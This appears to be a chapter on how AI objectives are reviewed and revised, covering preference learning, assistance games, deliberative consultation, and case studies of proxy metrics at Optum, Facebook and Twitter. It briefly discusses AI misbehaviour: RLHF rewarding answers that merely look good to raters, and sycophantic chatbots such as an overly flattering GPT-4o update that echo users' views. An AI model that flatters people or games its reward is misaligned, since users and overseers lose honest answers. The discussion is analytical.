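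Dobbe and colleagues trace indeterminacy to vagueness. Philosophers often illustrate vagueness by asking when a heap of sand stops being a heap if someone removes one grain at a time. Dobbe and colleagues match each of the three classic answers to the kind of feedback that people with a similar view of "safe" or "fair" tend to favour. The last column applies their scheme to the kidney formula.

| View | When the heap stops being a heap | Favoured feedback | For the kidney formula |
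|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | At an exact number of grains, which nobody knows | Preference learning: infer what people want from their choices | Estimate the right weight for waiting time from the choices of doctors and patients |
| Ontic incomparabilism | No fact settles it, even for someone who knows everything about the world | Refusal: people reject a specification as unsuitable | Let patients reject any formula that trades waiting against years of life |
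| Semantic indeterminism | Wherever a community's use of the word puts the boundary | Equitable outcomes: compare results across groups | Check whether old and young patients receive kidneys at similar rates |

None of these is enough by itself. Preference learning needs behavior to observe, and sometimes there is very little, or observing it would invade people's privacy. Refusal can stop a bad system but doesn't show what should replace it. Comparing outcomes requires a definition of fairness, and communities define it differently, so designers or stakeholders still have to choose one. The philosophy and the feedback are also less closely linked than the table suggests. For example, someone who believes that fairness has an exact boundary could still treat a refusal as good evidence that a formula has crossed it.

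Dobbe and colleagues also borrow the idea of parity from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are on a par when they are comparable in importance but so different in kind that neither is better and they aren't equal. Suppose a panel can't choose between a patient who has waited six years and another who would gain more years of life. If the two choices were equal, one more month of life for the second patient would decide the matter. If the panel is still torn, the choices are not equal, and a more precise estimate of life expectancy probably won't help. Chang was writing about a single person's choices, but among several stakeholders parity is also a political problem, because they have different interests and unequal power to settle it.

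Dobbe and colleagues want developers to bring such choices into the open by making room for dissent. They follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who thinks dissent keeps a majority's decisions open to correction. Dissent can challenge the objective itself, which a low rating cannot do. For example, a viewer who objects to star ratings altogether cannot express that by giving a video one star, because any rating only supplies more data to the system.

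Developers can't resolve every challenge to a system's objective before launch. Dobbe and colleagues suggest settling the disputes that would prevent the system from working and leaving the rest for stakeholders to evaluate. If dissent persists, the developer should still be able to choose not to build the system.

### The case for learning preferences instead

If an AI system could learn what people want by observing them, they might have little need to review its objective separately. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behavior should be its ultimate source of information about them. Such a machine would never treat its current estimate as final, so every user correction would serve as a small review.

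Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show how much behavior could count as evidence. They treat each human action as a choice from a set of options, and apply a general version of the formula that reward models use for pairs of answers:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Here $c$ is the option the person chose, the sum covers every option she had, $r$ is the reward function she has in mind, and $\beta$ is how reliably she picks the better option.

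Suppose a robot is heading for a rug and assigns a 20% probability to its owner minding, and she switches it off. If she minds, stopping the robot is worth 2 more to her than letting it continue, and if she doesn't, it is worth 2 less. With $\beta$ at 1, she would switch it off 88% of the time if she minds and 12% of the time if she doesn't. The robot should now raise its probability that she minds to 65%. Switching it off stops it at this rug and also gives it information about rugs in general.

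The same method works for spoken instructions, physical corrections and the state of a room. If there is an untrodden carpet between a robot and its goal, people have probably been avoiding it. The reward function a designer writes is also just evidence of the one they intended, and it is reliable in the situations they had in mind. Treating it this way addresses the problem of omissions well, because a robot that encounters a vase for the first time would infer that its reward function wasn't written with vases in mind.

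Learning from behavior is also fast, doesn't depend on who has time for a meeting, and may capture what people can't explain. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model score business proposals as each of nine experts had. Adding an expert's description of her criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts wrote these descriptions after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalizing. The model may also have used the descriptions badly, but the result is a reason not to rely only on what people say.

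The formal version of Russell's proposal is an assistance game, in which a person and an AI assistant share a reward that only the person knows at first. The assistant does well only if it achieves the person's real goal, so it gains nothing by fooling her into approving bad work. Ordinary RLHF, by contrast, can reward an answer that merely looks good to a rater.

The best experimental evidence comes from the video game Minecraft. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses without showing it the plans. The task had more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The assistant learned to predict both the goal and the person's next action, then used those predictions to plan.

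With a simulated builder, the new assistant built 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned to imitate a human helper built only 3%. In a study with real players, each person built the same house alone and with different helpers, in random order after a practice round. Players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. The new assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

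### Where each view has trouble

The Minecraft players could see the finished house as a transparent blueprint, so they knew the right answer and the assistant had to work it out. Assistance games usually assume the same setup. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states that the human knows the objective and the robot initially does not. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change over time, but requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. This excludes preferences that change because of the interaction, as when a patient hears another patient's story and reconsiders the formula.

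Learning a single reward from a divided public can also be misleading. If half of all patients strongly prefer formula A and half strongly prefer formula B, the standard model of ratings gives the two formulas equal scores. A learner would then wrongly infer that patients are indifferent. Separate models for each group would reveal the split, but someone would still have to decide what to do about it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that combining stakeholders' preferences ethically is an open problem. They also warn that if the robot's model of human behavior is wrong, it could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

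Behavior is an especially poor guide to what people would want on reflection. Someone who watches videos until 2 a.m. may be enjoying herself or failing to stop, and the viewing record is the same either way. People who never use a system leave no record, even if it affects them.

Dobbe and colleagues' approach has the opposite weakness. A developer who treats every dispute as a political choice will debate questions that an experiment could settle in a week. For example, two people who disagree about autoplay may agree once they learn how much sleep users lose because of it. Some objections are mistaken, and a review that gives every objection equal weight could make a good objective worse.

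It is sensible to start with the facts and with behavior, then see what disagreement remains. If people who understand the consequences are still divided, more preference data is unlikely to help. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) suggests a way to partly reconcile the two views. It revisits assistance games with incomplete preferences, which allow a person to leave two options unranked. An assistant could then represent that its user is torn, though it could not resolve the conflict for her.

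### Reflection, one case at a time

People can improve their standards without knowing the right ones in advance. In 1971, the philosopher John Rawls described a method he called reflective equilibrium. A person compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases. Where they conflict, she changes whichever she is less sure of, and she continues until they fit together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have since built formal models of the process, some of which include chance.

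A panel could use this method to review a formula for allocating kidneys. It might start with the plausible principle that each kidney should go to the patient who would gain the most years of life, then test that principle on three invented patients.

| Patient | Years gained | Years waited | Score: years gained | Score: plus 2 per year waited | Score: waiting credit capped at 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
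| Ann, 30 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| Ben, 61 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 23 | 23 |
| Carl, 70 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 26 | 16 |

The original principle ranks Ann first. But younger patients keep joining the list, so Ben might never get a kidney. The panel is more confident that this is unfair than that the principle is right, so it adds 2 points for each year of waiting. Ben now scores 23 and Ann 22, but Carl, who would gain only two years, comes first with 26. The panel thinks this wastes a kidney, so it caps the credit for waiting at 14 points, which puts Carl last.

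Sometimes people revise their judgement instead. Several members feel that a patient who damaged her kidneys through drug use should go to the back of the queue. They look for a principle to support this, but every one they try would also penalise a man who hurt his kidneys while skiing, and none of them wants that. They decide that their first reaction was a prejudice and drop it.

The panel then learns that patients from poorer areas tend to join the list later, after months of dialysis. The formula has been undercounting their wait, so the panel changes it to count from the first dialysis session. Bringing in such facts, along with broader theories, makes the equilibrium "wide". The panel stops when further cases no longer lead it to change anything, though a new treatment or an unusual patient could restart the process.

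*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) finds the same pattern in the training of language models. Human ratings and stakeholder feedback correspond to judgements about cases, a company's written principles to principles, and repeated training and evaluation to the adjustments. The comparison is useful, but in ordinary RLHF most of the adjustment goes one way, because ratings change the model but usually nobody shows raters the consequences of their ratings and asks whether they still agree with the ratings they gave.

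The panel needs to work through cases because, as *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues, a general principle doesn't settle how to apply it. Everyone on the panel might support "treat patients fairly" and still disagree about Ann and Ben. A panel that discusses only principles can therefore reach an agreement that fails in the first difficult case.

### By what standard is the standard judged?

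A critic may ask what makes the panel's final formula better than its first. If the panel answers that the final one is fairer, it needs a reason to accept its idea of fairness, then a reason for that reason, and stopping anywhere seems arbitrary. Choosing a procedure instead of a set of values doesn't avoid the problem. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process.

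Reflective equilibrium doesn't need an ultimate standard. Its parts support one another, as the answers in a crossword do, and any of them can change. But a consistent set of prejudices could also be in equilibrium. Considering facts and rival theories from outside the group makes this less likely but can't rule it out. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* links greater coherence in language models' judgements to greater accuracy and truthfulness. This is encouraging for questions with known answers, but it doesn't show that coherent values are good.

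People also often disagree less about procedure than about outcomes. Patients who disagree about how much waiting time should count may well agree that nobody should judge their own case, and that the panel should hear from people the formula would put last. When they share such standards, they can use them without first justifying them to everyone who might ever object.

The regress applies equally to leaving the objective alone. The original kidney formula also depended on a view of fairness, and keeping it would have meant endorsing that view again. A review only has to compare the available objectives and find one that does better by standards the participants can accept. The participants may be wrong, which is a good reason to record their reasoning and let a later review reopen the decision.

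### What each procedure can reveal

Different ways of asking people bring out different information.

| Procedure | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Quick reactions to specific outputs from many users | Objections to the objective itself, and harm to people who don't use the system |
| Surveys and polls | How opinion divides across a population | Reasons, and answers to questions nobody included |
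| Interviews and focus groups | Reasons, and problems the designers had not thought of | How common each view is |
| Deliberative groups | Which views people keep after hearing facts and objections | The views of people who can't spare the time |
| Standing complaint channels | Problems that appear after launch | People who have given up, or don't know that the system affects them |

Tessler and colleagues add that polls are sensitive to wording and that group pressure can bias focus groups. Online tools such as Pol.is let thousands of people submit short statements and vote on one another's. These tools show where opinion clusters, but they may miss people's reasoning because they collect votes on separate statements.

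Reasons matter because people can make the same choice with opposite aims. One patient may reject a formula because she thinks it ignores urgency, and another because she thinks it gives urgency too much weight. A poll would record both as rejecting the formula, but any revision that satisfied one would displease the other. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* therefore argues that people who set health priorities should consider the public's reasons as well as its choices.

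The political scientist James Fishkin describes a three-way conflict between counting everyone equally, including as many people as possible, and having them think carefully together, so no single procedure does all three well. A referendum counts everyone equally and can include a whole population, but voters may never discuss the question. An open online forum includes many people and lets them argue, but organised groups can dominate it. A citizens' assembly brings together a small, roughly representative group and gives its members an equal voice and time to think, but it can't include millions of people.

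A developer can avoid some of these problems by using several procedures in turn. Complaints and interviews are good for finding out what the dispute is about. A deliberative group can then work through the options, and a survey can test whether people outside the group accept the result. If the survey comes first, it will measure opinions on a question the developer chose before learning what the dispute was about.

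### Does deliberation change people's judgements?

An experiment on deliberation can't rely only on comparing opinions before and after a discussion, since some of the change might have happened without it. Lin and colleagues asked their experts to score some of the business proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% dropped by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. The study had nine experts, and Lin and colleagues don't give the number of repeated scores. There may have been as few as eight, since all three percentages are multiples of one eighth. This is far too little data to estimate how stable expert opinion is, but it does show that experts' scores can change over a few months.

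A control group solves this problem, and *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberations in six middle-income countries that used one. One group in each country spent about ten hours over two days discussing policy proposals and questioning experts. They talked in groups of eight to ten on a video platform whose software managed the queue of speakers and prompted anyone who had stayed quiet. A control group skipped the discussions but answered the same final survey.

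*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested an AI mediator with 5,734 British adults, most of them in groups of about five. Participants discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The mediator, called the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, first collected each person's opinion in private. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. Members voted on them and wrote critiques of the winner, and the system produced new versions.

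The researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as the mediator, with a bonus for writing statements the group liked. Participants preferred the system's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The system's statements were about 20% longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

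People preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have valued it more because of the extra work they had put in, so the researchers tested this with another 245 people. All of them wrote critiques, then ranked revised statements from two versions of the system, only one of which was given the critiques. They preferred the statements that drew on the critiques.

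Views also moved closer together after mediation. The gap between the percentages of a group that agreed and disagreed with a position, which is 60 points for a group split 80 to 20, grew after mediation but not when people exchanged opinions directly. So the form of a deliberation matters, and letting people see one another's opinions may change little on its own. Support for the majority's position increased, although the revised statements gave minority critiques more than proportional weight.

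This evidence has limits for someone reviewing an objective. Each question took about 15 minutes, and participants gave their final opinions immediately afterwards, so we can't tell whether their new judgements would last. A group that converges also hasn't necessarily reached a better answer. Tessler and Bakker's team summarise earlier research on citizens' assemblies, which found that they can bring opinions together or drive them apart, and can lead to better or worse decisions.

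The Habermas Machine also has its own objective, predicted endorsement, which is a proxy for real agreement. A statement that kidney allocation should be "fair and compassionate" might win nearly everyone's support without settling any disagreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews similar criticisms and concludes that participants must be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the Habermas Machine a very controlled form of deliberation because participants never talk directly to each other.

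Deliberation can even break up an agreement. *Unleashing the transformative power of deliberation with contextual citizens* models people who look at an issue through different frames. Two people who agree at first may disagree after a single round of discussion, because each has learned to see the issue in the other's terms. This can be useful in a review, because a consensus that breaks up as soon as people explain their reasons would probably have broken up after launch too, when it would have done more harm.

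Developers might also use a chatbot to interview stakeholders, but *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that a sycophantic model repeats each person's own view back to her, so she never encounters the opposing one. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both followed users' views on contested questions, and their changes of position rarely rested on good grounds. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish revising a position because of a new reason from giving in to pressure. That distinction is also a good test for human groups, although the researchers accept that people may disagree about which reasons count as principled.

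### When asking people goes wrong

The people who take part may differ from the people affected. Tessler and Evans's team note that groups with more time, better coordination or more knowledge of the process can dominate consultations. Selecting participants at random and paying them both help. *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* describes a one-day Danish assembly that paid each participant 500 kroner and met online on a Sunday so that fewer people would have to miss work. The assembly still excluded anyone without a computer or tablet that had a camera or microphone.

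Consultation can also let people speak without giving them any power. Dobbe and colleagues report concerns that companies are adopting the methods of participatory design without their substance. They distinguish exit, the ability to stop using a system, from voice, the ability to change it. Someone who dislikes a video service can in principle leave, but a kidney patient can't choose another national waiting list, so she has only voice. Before a consultation starts, its organisers should be able to name a result that would make them change the objective, because a consultation that can't change it is only publicity.

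Whoever writes the questions has a lot of control over the answers. A video service might ask viewers which of two recommendations they prefer and never ask whether it should recommend videos after midnight. The Danish assembly gave participants more control. Its three experts looked at screening from different perspectives and answered questions instead of giving presentations, so that participants could decide what the problem was. Even a large survey, such as OpenAI's survey of public views on its Model Spec, depends on what the company chooses to ask.

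Sometimes voting can't produce a stable answer however fair the procedure is. Suppose three equal groups rank three priorities for a kidney formula:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waiting time | Urgency | Years gained |
| 2 | Urgency | Years gained | Waiting time |
| 3 | Years gained | Waiting time | Urgency |

Two of the three groups prefer waiting time to urgency, two prefer urgency to years gained, and two prefer years gained to waiting time, so each option loses to another. If the chair first holds a vote between waiting time and urgency, then pits the winner against years gained, years gained wins. If she starts with urgency against years gained, waiting time wins. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can always produce a consistent group ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable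 conditions.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) notes that Arrow's conditions may not apply to AI systems, which could, for example, consider how strongly people feel. But Tessler and colleagues doubt that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and counting it would reward people who exaggerate. The Habermas Machine uses rankings partly for this reason.

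Eckersley is more worried about conflicts within a single person's ethics. Imagine 100 people who each have a welfare of 10. Making them all slightly happier and adding 100 people whose lives are just worth living, with a welfare of 1, doesn't seem to make things worse. Giving all 200 a welfare of 6 seems better still, since both equality and total welfare rise. But repeating these steps leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which most people think is worse than the original 100, so steps that each seem right form a circle. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several results of this kind, which could matter to a health system that has to weigh length of life, quality of life and fertility.

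People's choices will contain the same circle, so learning from them doesn't solve the problem. Eckersley recommends giving a system an uncertain objective instead. Such a system can assign a probability to each ranking of the options, but it still can't avoid every conflict. If $n$ principles form a circle, every complete ranking breaks at least one of them. The probabilities of breaking each principle therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is $1/n$ or more. With three principles, at least one has a one-in-three or greater chance of being broken.

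Alternatively, the system can leave some options unranked, but it then needs another way to act, such as asking a person or searching for an option that is clearly better. Neither is ideal, and a person who takes over will face the same dilemma, but at least the system won't present an arbitrary choice as a calculation. A review could likewise report that two options are on a par and say who will choose between them.

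A change in the people themselves is the hardest failure to notice. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it value capture when people adopt a simplified, usually numerical version of their own values and let it dominate their thinking. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier, and a year later she cares about her step count even when her knees hurt. People are tempted to live by numbers because numbers are clearer and easier to share than the values they replace.

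A review is supposed to compare the proxy with the intended goal, and value capture removes the difference between them. If a video service asks its creators whether minutes watched is a good measure, some will have spent years judging their own work by it. They may sincerely say yes, and their behavior will agree with their answers, so preference learning would make the same mistake. (AI systems can also influence what people want more directly, which raises further problems of control.)

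Some changes of this kind are not capture. A patient who starts tracking her blood pressure may come to care about it because she has learned how it affects her heart. She has not been captured if she can still say what the number is for and would ignore it if it stopped serving that purpose. Reviewers can test for capture by asking people about good and bad cases before mentioning the metric. They can also ask newcomers, people who left, and people who never saw the score. If those groups describe a good video in terms that long-standing creators no longer use, the metric may have changed the creators' standards, and the creators' approval is weak evidence that the metric is the right one.

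## Changing the measure, its weights or its limits

Once a review has found a fault in a numerical objective, someone has to change the formula, though the edit may be tiny. Researchers made a hospital algorithm much fairer by changing the one variable it predicted, and Facebook changed what its users saw by changing how many points a comment was worth. Finding out whether such an edit has helped is much harder than making it.

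### A hospital program that predicted the wrong thing

Many American hospitals run care-management programs that give patients with complicated health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to decide which patients to consider. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a widely used one sold by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

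The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, without any information about race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored in the top 3% for the program and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile. The goal was to help the people with the greatest health needs.

Cost was a defensible proxy for need. Insurers record it carefully, sick people usually cost more, and one purpose of the program was to save money. The industry also commonly judged algorithms by it. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, so a developer who chose another target would probably have scored worse.

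Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, so they could compare the same scores with two different outcomes. They found that Black and white patients with the same score had almost the same costs. At the median score, care over the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

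The results for health were very different. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

This happened because people who need care don't always get it. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Possible reasons include poor transport, demands from work or children, distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat them. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately would therefore still underestimate Black patients' needs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the model would have passed a conventional test of validity.

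To estimate the size of the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a list on which they replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% is for a hypothetical case in which Black and white patients with equal scores are equally healthy, and none of the algorithms the researchers later trained reached that share.

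### Trying other targets

The researchers then trained three new algorithms on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The algorithms had the same inputs and training method and differed only in their targets. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

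| Target | Share of all patients' total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group's share of total spending fell by 4.4 percentage points, but its share of avoidable spending fell by only half a point. Care-management programs work mainly by preventing health crises that lead to emergency care, so a hospital would lose little of what it wanted from the program.

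Doctors had a say in who enrolled, but their judgement did little to correct the scores and was a poor substitute for a better target. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had filled the same number of places with the patients whose predicted health was worst.

After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, the company repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the data and training process but changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

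These figures show whom the revised algorithm would rank differently, but not whether the change would make anyone healthier. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need, because a doctor can't diagnose a patient who never comes in. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges this problem and recommends comparing several measures of health.

The researchers hoped to include an improved target in a future version of the product. Within days of the study's publication, New York regulators called on UnitedHealth to show that there was no problem with the algorithm or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). In a statement that appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, Optum said it appreciated the researchers' work but called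 their conclusion "misleading".

It is unclear what happened to the revised target. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to a Senate committee, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, so a successful test on old records evidently isn't enough to get an industry to change its measure. He did not say whether Optum's algorithm was among those still in use.

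### Facebook's points for comments and reactions

Facebook's revision began with research on well-being, which the company summarized in a late 2017 publication. The studies suggested that people may feel worse when they scroll passively through social media but may benefit from interacting with people they care about. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, then announced that the goal of Facebook's product teams would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions".

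In Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, Jonathan Stray reconstructs how Facebook changed its formula for ranking posts. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people which content they had found most meaningful, used their answers to build a model that predicted meaningful interactions, and added those predictions to the formula. The predictions were therefore a proxy for survey answers, the answers a proxy for meaningful interactions, and those interactions a proxy for well-being. An error at any of these steps could make the ranking worse for users.

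The panel supplied data for the new measure, but users had no say in which measure Facebook chose. Stray considers this a risk, because a company can easily become paternalistic when it decides what is good for people. He admits that nobody quite knows how to ask billions of users which metric they would prefer.

A related change to Facebook's video product reduced the time people spent on the site by about 5% in the last quarter of 2017, or roughly 50 million hours a day. This large loss by the old measure shows that the company had changed its priorities, but not that anyone felt better. Stray's main criticism is that Facebook never published an evaluation of the effects on well-being.

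The weights became public in 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported on leaked company documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a significant comment was worth 30. Facebook also adjusted the points for how close the people interacting were. Ignoring that adjustment, four significant comments, even insulting ones, counted for more than 100 likes.

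Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the new ranking had led them to post more negative content. The formula was supposed to reward conversations between friends, but it also rewarded publishers and politicians who could start arguments among strangers.

In 2020, the company adjusted the formula again, reducing the boost for health and civic posts that it expected people to reshare widely. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) reports that Facebook also cut the weight of the angry reaction from 5 to 4 in 2018 and to zero in September 2020, after its data scientists had linked that reaction to misinformation and low-quality news. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and they remained as active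 as before, although staff had worried for years about losing engagement.

Facebook could have checked for this problem before launch by asking its panel about the posts that scored highest under the new formula. If the panelists did not find those posts meaningful, the weights were wrong, even if the goal was good.

### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform can also ask people which posts they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this approach with Twitter's engagement ranking, which used predictions of actions such as replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet.

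In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about these tweets, shown in random order. The table compares the engagement ranking with the most recent tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers about the most recent tweets varied.

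| Outcome | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Readers' own anger | +0.27 |
| Readers' own happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own experiments that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. But participants only slightly preferred the tweets it selected to the most recent ones, and for political tweets they preferred the most recent. Time on the site was therefore a misleading measure of what people said they wanted from political tweets.

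Milli and colleagues then simulated a ranking based on those answers. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, −1 if they did not and 0 if they were indifferent. They selected the ten highest-scoring tweets from each person's pool of about 20. Compared with the engagement ranking, this selection was less angry, partisan and hostile, and it made readers happier.

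However, the selection became less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It became less hostile mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under engagement ranking. A platform that adopted this objective might please its users while showing them more of what they already believed.

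A small change to the ranking reduced this problem. If a person says yes to six tweets, is indifferent to eight and says no to six, the top ten must include the six they said yes to, but the other four can be any of the eight. Milli and colleagues originally broke such ties at random. When they instead put tweets that were not hostile to a political group first, hostile content fell sharply and people did not see more from their own side.

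Swapping tweets with equal scores can't change the total score, so the improvement involved no loss on stated preferences. A platform with a finer rating scale would have fewer ties and might have to accept lower satisfaction to get the same result.

The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had selected about half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to prefer. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. More importantly, nobody had written tweets to suit the new ranking. If a platform adopted it, people seeking attention would learn what users say yes to, just as they had learned what provokes comments.

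### Naming the change and rescoring old data

A revision can change the target, a weight or a limit, or retire the measure. People who propose a revision should say which of these it would do, because the risks differ.

| Change | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Predict chronic conditions instead of cost | Whom the new target fails to count, such as patients without a diagnosis |
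| Weight | Give angry reactions 0 points instead of 5 | Which posts rise and fall, and who produces them |
| Limit | Cap recommendations of misleading videos | How much the main score falls, and whether the system finds content just outside the definition |
| Retirement | Stop using the algorithm | What people will use to make the decision instead |

Removing an input is different from these changes. The hospital algorithm never used race, but its target still disadvantaged Black patients. The *Playbook* therefore advises organisations to focus on the target before debating inputs. Inputs may still matter when a developer can't obtain a better target, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the hospital case to study how the choice of inputs affects which patients get help.

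The right weights depend on the decision. In a care-management program, every patient who joins without needing help takes a place from someone else, so the hospital needs scores that are accurate across their whole range. In an emergency department, the score decides who gets a quick first assessment, which takes relatively few resources. Missing a critical condition is far worse than assessing someone who turns out to be fine. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, in order to build a better target for that decision. They then worked with physicians and data scientists to turn the list into diagnoses and test results that a computer could find in medical records.

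Developers can apply a candidate formula to old data before anyone relies on it. This takes few resources and need not involve much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes AEquity, a tool its developers used to compare total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets, using records from 1,024 patients, or 3% of the data available.

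The cases where the old and new formulas disagree are the most informative. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 places and the two formulas choose the same patients for 700 of them. The revision would give places to 300 people and take them from 300 others. Doctors could read a sample of both groups' records and judge whether the exchange was reasonable. An average score for the whole list would not show which patients lose their places.

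Old data are less useful when they leave out the people or outputs that a revision is meant to reach. The *Playbook* describes a health organisation that wanted to find patients with poorly controlled diabetes, although many people had never had the relevant blood test. It trained its algorithm only on patients with test results, because counting untested people as healthy would have taught the algorithm to overlook those who rarely saw a doctor. It then used the algorithm to make predictions for the untested people and planned to send home testing kits to those at the highest predicted risk.

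Rescoring also works better for some systems than for others. If a platform already predicts likes, comments and reactions separately, its engineers can change the weights and immediately see a new ranking. A language model has to be retrained before anyone can see what it would write under a new reward. Rescoring its old answers shows only which of its existing behaviours the new reward would favour.

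### Releasing a revision in stages

After rescoring, the organisation can run both formulas on new cases while still using the old one to make decisions. This reveals practical problems, such as missing data, without affecting anyone. The organisation can then randomly assign people to the old or new version and compare the results. The comparison needs some measure that the revision was not designed to raise. OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic GPT-4o update is an example of the problem, because it relied partly on the same kind of user ratings that had helped train the update.

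A small trial can also miss changes in what people post. If a platform tries a new ranking on 1% of its users, few creators will change their posts to suit it, but they will have a strong reason to do so once everyone gets it. Milli and colleagues point out that even a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect of ranking on political polarisation, could not measure the effects of such changes. One solution is to try the new ranking on a whole country or language community, so that most creators and their audiences are in the same trial.

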